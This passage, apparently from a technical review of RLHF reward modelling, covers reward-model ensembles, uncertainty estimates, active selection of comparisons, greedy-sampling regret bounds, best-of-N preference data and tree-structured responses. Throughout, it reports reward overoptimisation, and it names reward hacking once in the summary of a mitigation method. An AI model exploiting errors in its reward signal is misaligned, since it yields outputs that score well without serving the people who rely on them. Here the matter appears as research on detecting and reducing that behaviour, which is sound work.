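The most favourable results for ensembles come from experiments with a simulated annotator. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in the random initial weights of their last layer and the order of the data. They optimised the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt showed no overoptimisation when it used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Using the average led to overoptimisation when 25% of the labels were wrong. Ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

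In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

The variance between ensemble members is more informative here than the final scores. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the members' average score, but only about 20% when the variance penalty was added. The ensemble therefore detected part of the policy's move away from the data, even though all its members came from the same pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that even three linear heads on one shared network reduced overoptimisation, as measured by a simulated gold reward.

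Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human labels, were less optimistic. One possible reason is that a gold model may share errors with the reward models it is used to test, as Gao and colleagues warned. For example, both may overrate long answers or lists.

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in human judgement. Each of their reward models outputs a mean and a variance. The variance is meant to capture the randomness, and disagreement among three such models measures epistemic uncertainty. The team trained the models on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence as well as on comparisons. Predictions with low uncertainty were more accurate, and the models disagreed more about arithmetic prompts, which stood in for unfamiliar material.

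Lou and colleagues then used uncertainty in policy training. In repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, training on all pairs made the policy worse, while training on only the less uncertain half made it better than a policy trained with the recommended reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy beat its starting point 60.2% of the time without a penalty on uncertain responses, and more often with one. The most lenient of the three thresholds they tried worked best, because stricter ones left too little to learn from.

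These gains provide little evidence about ensembles, because both experiments appear to have used the variance from a single model. That variance was also higher on arithmetic, so it evidently increases with unfamiliar material as well as with noisy judgement. However, language models were known to do arithmetic badly, and it isn't necessarily missing from the training data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Most of this work makes the same assumption without stating it. Errors shared across an ensemble violate the assumption because they can be large where the measured uncertainty is small. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small simulated tasks, but its ensemble consists of value networks, which predict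 future reward, and its annotators are synthetic.

### Counting how often each trajectory was compared

Another approach estimates uncertainty from the number of comparisons. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, observe that some trajectories in a dataset appear in many comparisons and others in very few. They model each trajectory's chance of beating an average one with a Beta distribution, which narrows as wins and losses accumulate. With a uniform prior, three wins in four comparisons give an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18, while 75 wins in 100 give an estimate of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

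A neural network learns these distributions and extends them to new trajectories. The policy maximises its average return over the worst outcomes, so it avoids uncertain options. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal beyond a risky region where random noise disturbed its movement.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean reward in the worst tenth of runs | Steps in the risky region |
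|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| Ensemble with a cautious policy | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51 |
| Xu and colleagues, without the comparison counts | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 |
| Xu and colleagues, full method | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

The full method avoided the risky region best, and its bad runs were better than the other methods' bad runs, but its average reward was lower than the ensemble's. Removing the comparison counts doubled the time spent in the region, which shows that they contributed. In three mazes, the method also entered the risky areas less than the ensembles did.

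However, the design of the experiment favours the method. The noise made trajectories through the risky region more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. The dangerous trajectories were therefore also the rare ones, which need not be true in other settings. In a smaller test with two language models, the method also reduced harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

Counts measure how much data there is about a trajectory, not how well the data cover its features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparing a hundred different pairs of routes once each can determine the weights as well as comparing one pair a hundred times, but the low counts would wrongly make those routes look uncertain. High counts also wouldn't reveal that the dataset where speed and clearance always rise together has no comparisons that trade one off against the other.

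### Sparse data or missing coverage

All of these methods can detect sparse data to some extent. Only the Bayesian linear head is certain to show high uncertainty in a direction with no data, and only for features that its network computes. If those features don't distinguish a route that passes close to the vase from one that doesn't, H cannot represent any uncertainty about the difference. An ensemble detects missing coverage only if its members happen to make different predictions where data is missing.

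The experiments with deliberate ambiguity suggest that this varies a lot. In Chen and colleagues' gridworld with the glass of water, some runs learned the false goal and others didn't, so an ensemble would have revealed the ambiguity. In Hwang and colleagues' Pull task, accuracy with camera images fell to 5% when the colours were swapped. Any two networks that each get 5% right must agree on at least 90% of the pairs, so an ensemble of them would have shown little uncertainty while being almost always wrong.

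Low uncertainty is therefore poor evidence that the data cover a response. High uncertainty is more useful, and the results suggest that penalizing it often helps.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026), which studies navigation, recommends checking any uncertainty signal against actual failures before relying on it. For reward models, a researcher could remove every comparison whose options differ on some known feature, train on the rest, and see whether the uncertainty rises on the removed pairs. None of the experiments described here included this test, although it would take very little effort in a simulated task.

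## Trials of ways to choose which comparisons to collect

A learner that can estimate its uncertainty can use the estimate to choose which pairs people should compare next. How many labels this saves depends on how unevenly random pairs cover the features. If only one random pair in 1,000 differs on some feature, getting 100 labels that help estimate that feature's weight takes about 100,000 random comparisons, or 100 chosen ones.

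If random pairs already differ on every feature, choosing pairs well reduces the number of labels needed by much less. For the robot owner's weight on speed, routes 2.4 units apart give about twice as much information per label as routes one unit apart, so the best choice of pair would only halve the number needed.

### The least-covered pair

Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover least. Let x be the feature difference of a candidate pair and Σ the covariance of the feature differences so far. The rule picks the pair with the highest

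score = √( xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x )

Suppose the robot's owner has compared ten pairs of routes, each pair differing by one unit of time saved and equal in clearance. Σ then has a 1 in the entry for speed and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 0.1, another pair of this kind scores 1/√1.1, or 0.95. A pair that differs only by one unit of clearance scores 1/√0.1, or 3.16, so the rule picks it. Whatever the owner answers, the next clearance pair scores 2.29 and the next speed pair 1.00, so the rule keeps choosing clearance pairs until there are ten comparisons of each kind.

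Another rule is to ask about the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50%, since those answers are the hardest to predict. After the ten speed comparisons, a fit that starts from zero still gives clearance a weight of zero, so it predicts 50% for the clearance pair. It also predicts 50% for two identical routes, where the owner's choice would be pure noise. This rule therefore ranks the two pairs equally, whereas the coverage rule gives the identical routes a score of zero.

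The coverage rule has a weakness too, because it favours large differences in any direction. A pair in which one route is five units faster scores 4.77, more than the clearance pair, although the fitted model already predicts with 99.9% probability that the owner will pick the faster route. Multiplying the squared score by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice, corrects this. The speed pair then scores 0.02 and the clearance pair 2.5.

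### Label savings with language models

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested four selection rules with a large reward model as the simulated annotator. For each prompt, Google's small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the rule chose two of them for comparison:

- Passive sampling took two at random.
- Boltzmann sampling favoured responses with a high learned reward.
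- Infomax took the pair for which the members of an ensemble of ten reward models disagreed most about the probability of the choice.
- Double Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and took its favourite response, then kept drawing members until one had a different favourite.

Infomax belongs to an older family of methods that look for the most informative question. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues published an active method for learning reward functions from preferences in robotics.

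The researchers graded each reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt. With about 3,000 comparisons, double Thompson sampling matched what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat Boltzmann sampling, which uses a single reward model and no uncertainty estimate. The single model and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well, so the advantage probably came from the uncertainty estimates.

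Infomax did very well early on but later did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses labels on responses that earlier comparisons have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only responses that at least one ensemble member scores highest. (The printed pseudocode for infomax divides raw rewards, whereas the Bradley–Terry model divides their exponentials. This would have worsened infomax's results if the experiments did the same.) *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It proves that some existing exploration methods can be inefficient and proposes targeting the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

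The tenfold saving may be an overestimate, because every learner trained on only its latest 3,200 comparisons. A passive learner trained on all 30,000 might have done better.

Several of the same researchers later ran a larger trial. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 simulated comparisons, each for a different prompt. They compared four procedures:

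- The offline procedure collected all the comparisons from the starting policy, then trained the reward model and the policy once.
- The periodic procedure retrained both from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons and collected the next ones from the new policy.
- The online procedure updated both after every 64 comparisons, each between two random responses out of 16 from the current policy.
- The information-directed procedure also worked online, but compared the two of the 16 responses for which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most about the choice.

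The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from online updating and pair selection together, and the researchers give no separate figure for selection. They put the reduction from earlier active methods at two- to fivefold, on narrower sets of prompts.

They also project that a million comparisons would achieve the same result as a billion offline ones. This is weak evidence for a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed, because it extends the offline curve 5,000-fold beyond the data and uses a formula in which both procedures' win rates against the starting policy eventually reach 100%.

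In one example from the study, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The selection rule picked the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The ensemble disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair that a rule based on closeness might well have picked. This example comes from before any training, when the ensemble members were random functions of the language model's features. Their disagreement could only reflect how different the two responses' features were, so at this stage the rule works much like the least-covered-pair rule.

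The selection rule here is essentially infomax, which did poorly in the earlier trial. It probably did better here partly because the 16 candidates came from the improving policy, so few were responses the learner could already identify as poor.

### Control tasks and null results

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies active selection to simulated robot-arm tasks. The robot plans by simulating trajectories with a learned world model. While labels are available, it adds an uncertainty bonus to each trajectory's predicted reward, which leads it to explore unfamiliar behaviour. It then requests labels for pairs of clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Once the label budget runs out, it stops planning this way and follows its learned policy. A pessimistic learner instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which makes sense when no more labels can be collected.

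On most tasks, the robot succeeded earlier than robots trained with other methods, including one that planned without the bonus. Succeeding earlier doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer labels, though, and the method changes both how the robot explores and which clips are chosen.

Other trials found no benefit, including Gleave and Irving's selection by ensemble disagreement and Tien and colleagues' repeated rounds of new comparisons. Gleave and Irving's uncertainty estimates were poor, so their rule had little useful information for choosing comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues also let their rules choose from more pairs, since 100 responses per prompt form 4,950 possible pairs. They judged the result only by how well it found good responses, which hardly depends on accuracy on poor ones.

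The three studies that report gains all used simulated annotators. People may find the selected pairs harder to judge than random ones, and the extra label noise would reduce the gains.

### When greedy sampling is enough

Some theorists argue that deliberate exploration is unnecessary when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse a procedure that never calculates uncertainty. Each round, it compares one response from the current policy with one from the starting policy, refits the reward model by maximum likelihood, and adopts the policy that is best under the new reward model and the KL penalty.

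Regret here is the total shortfall of the policies used over T rounds compared with the best policy under the true reward and the same KL penalty. It grows only as log T, whereas the usual bounds without a KL penalty grow as √T. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring the shortfall below ε grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

The argument relies on the KL penalty and a limited range of rewards. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength β. As before, the best policy for any candidate reward r multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. Both e^(r/β) and the constant lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so the new probability is between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the starting probability. A response that is likely under the best policy therefore can't be too rare under the starting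 policy, so ordinary sampling eventually finds it.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, sharpen the result, and their proof for a learner that observes rewards directly is easy to follow. The shortfall in round t is at most 1/β times the average squared error in the learned reward, measured on responses from a policy of the form above. Under the policies that collected the data, the squared error falls roughly as 1/t. Moving from those policies to the one in question raises it by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives the log T. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the regret is likewise of order

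(1/β) × e^(2/β) × log T × log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds.

The factor e^(2/β), which also appeared in the earlier bound on coverage under a KL penalty, becomes enormous when the penalty is weak. Methods that add a bonus for uncertainty have bounds that depend instead on the eluder dimension, a measure of how many times new options can surprise a learner. If the eluder dimension were 4,096 and T were 10,000, the greedy bound would be smaller only for β above about a third, ignoring constants. Coste and colleagues' ensembles worked with a KL penalty of 0.01. At that strength, the factor would be e²⁰⁰ even if rewards ranged only from 0 to 1, making the greedy bound too large to be useful.

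The simulations agree with the theory but are very small. With six options and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimistic methods. Wang and colleagues used three contexts, three options and five candidate reward functions, and let the learner observe rewards instead of comparisons. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the method with an uncertainty bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate, but higher regret when the penalty was weak.

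In work on language models, Dwaracherla and colleagues tried a version of Boltzmann sampling with separate temperatures for the two responses, which can pair the top-scoring response with a random one, much as the greedy procedure does. It didn't improve on ordinary Boltzmann sampling, which needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe how regret grows and don't rule out a tenfold difference in the number of labels.

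### Pairs built from the best of N responses

Developers often build each pair by drawing N responses, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that changing N has opposite effects on reward gaps and coverage.

The effect on the gaps is easiest to derive when the rejected response is an independent draw from the base policy. Let u be the share of the base policy's responses that the judge ranks below a given one. The chosen response has density N × u^(N−1), as in best-of-N sampling, and the rejected one has density 1. If a pair consists of responses A and B, the odds that A was the chosen one are therefore (u_A/u_B)^(N−1), and the Bradley–Terry fit gives

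reward gap = (N − 1) × log(u_A/u_B)

The fitted reward for a response better than 90% of the others is higher than for a median one by 0.59 at N = 2 and by 4.1 at N = 8. The fitted reward keeps the judge's ranking, but its scale depends on N and on the base policy. Wider gaps make an error in the fitted reward less likely to reverse the order of a pair.

But a large N leaves few comparisons among ordinary responses. If the rejected response comes from the same batch, both responses are below the median only when all N responses are, which happens in 25% of batches at N = 2 and 0.4% at N = 8. Pairing the best response with the worst removes even more intermediate comparisons. Connectivity, which in the earlier theorem limits how far errors can spread beyond the compared pairs, can fall exponentially as N grows.

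In a simulation with a known reward, larger N gave better accuracy when the dataset was small. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to ten points more accurate than N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues didn't see this reversal with responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where larger N was never less accurate and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They suggest that accuracy on the test pairs, which weren't spread evenly over all responses, depended less on connectivity.

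Whether N = 16 saves labels depends on how we count them. Finding the best of 16 responses by pairwise comparison takes 15 judgements, because each judgement eliminates one response. Pukdee and colleagues give log₂ N, or four, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. At 15 judgements each, the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720, against 8,192 for the larger dataset. A large N saves effort only if the judge can pick the best response at a glance, as people sometimes can with images.

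Developers can also change which responses the base policy produces. By the formula, the gap between two responses widens when more of the base policy's responses rank between them. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend including many mediocre answers for safety, because these rank between harmful and acceptable ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

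### Responses that share a beginning

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose generating responses as a tree. The language model writes an opening, continues it in two or more ways, and branches again later. Each path from the root to a leaf is a full response, and annotators compare pairs of these responses. When two responses share an opening, the comparison concerns only what follows it.

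Their theory treats responses as points in a network, with links between those that people compared and those that the pretrained model treats as similar. The uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses is the variance that accumulates along the path between them. They conclude that, for n comparisons, arranging responses in a tree can reduce the average uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n / log log n compared with writing them independently.

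That factor is the most favourable limit of a more general result. For very diverse tasks and limited data, the factor is

(log n)^(1−α) / log log n

where α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly similar responses fall into tight clusters as we divide them more finely. With 20,000 comparisons and all constants ignored, this is 4.3 as α approaches 0, 1.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.5 at α = 0.9, so the tree could even be worse at realistic sizes. When the links between similar responses add almost no variance, independent responses have the advantage, by a factor of 2.5 at α = 0.5. For less diverse tasks, the two designs come out equal.

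The experiments used about 20,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 for each design. The policy trained with tree data won 74% of comparisons in dialogue, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summarisation, or 65% on average. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so the policies may have learned its particular preferences, although a further check against ground-truth labels favoured trees too. The win rates support the design but don't test the formula, because the experiments didn't measure uncertainty or vary n to see how the advantage grows. Another advantage of trees is that annotators who skip the shared openings have about a fifth less text to read.

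### Comparing the policy's own responses

Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so collecting new comparisons from the current policy puts labels where these errors do the most harm. A policy's coverage number for its own responses is 1, so the reward model's average error on its training distribution is also its average error on the policy's responses. If each update is small, the next policy's coverage number stays close to 1.

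In the earlier example, the base policy produces an overrated bad response once in 10,000 times. A thousand comparisons of the base policy's responses would probably miss it. After training with a KL penalty of β = 1, a thousand new comparisons of the trained policy's responses would include it about 30 times and would soon reveal the mistake.

The method doesn't correct the opposite mistake. Suppose an excellent response is equally rare in the base policy but has a learned reward of −5. Training at β = 1 cuts its probability to about one in 1.5 million, so a million comparisons of the new policy's responses would include it only once or twice. Selecting the most uncertain pair doesn't help if the response never appears among the candidates. Wu and colleagues' procedure partly avoids this problem because one response in every pair comes from the starting policy, so a million comparisons would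 include the excellent response about 100 times.

The policy's responses can also become too similar. If all the robot's routes pass equally close to the vase, the reward model again can't learn from comparing them how much clearance matters. Asghari and colleagues kept some variety when collecting comparisons by sampling each token from the five most likely ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method addresses the problem more directly by comparing the current policy with a fixed reference policy. Neither approach covers prompts or situations missing from the collection, and Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

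Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even though new labels kept arriving. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. This changed the policy update but not how they chose pairs, so a lack of data probably didn't cause the collapse.
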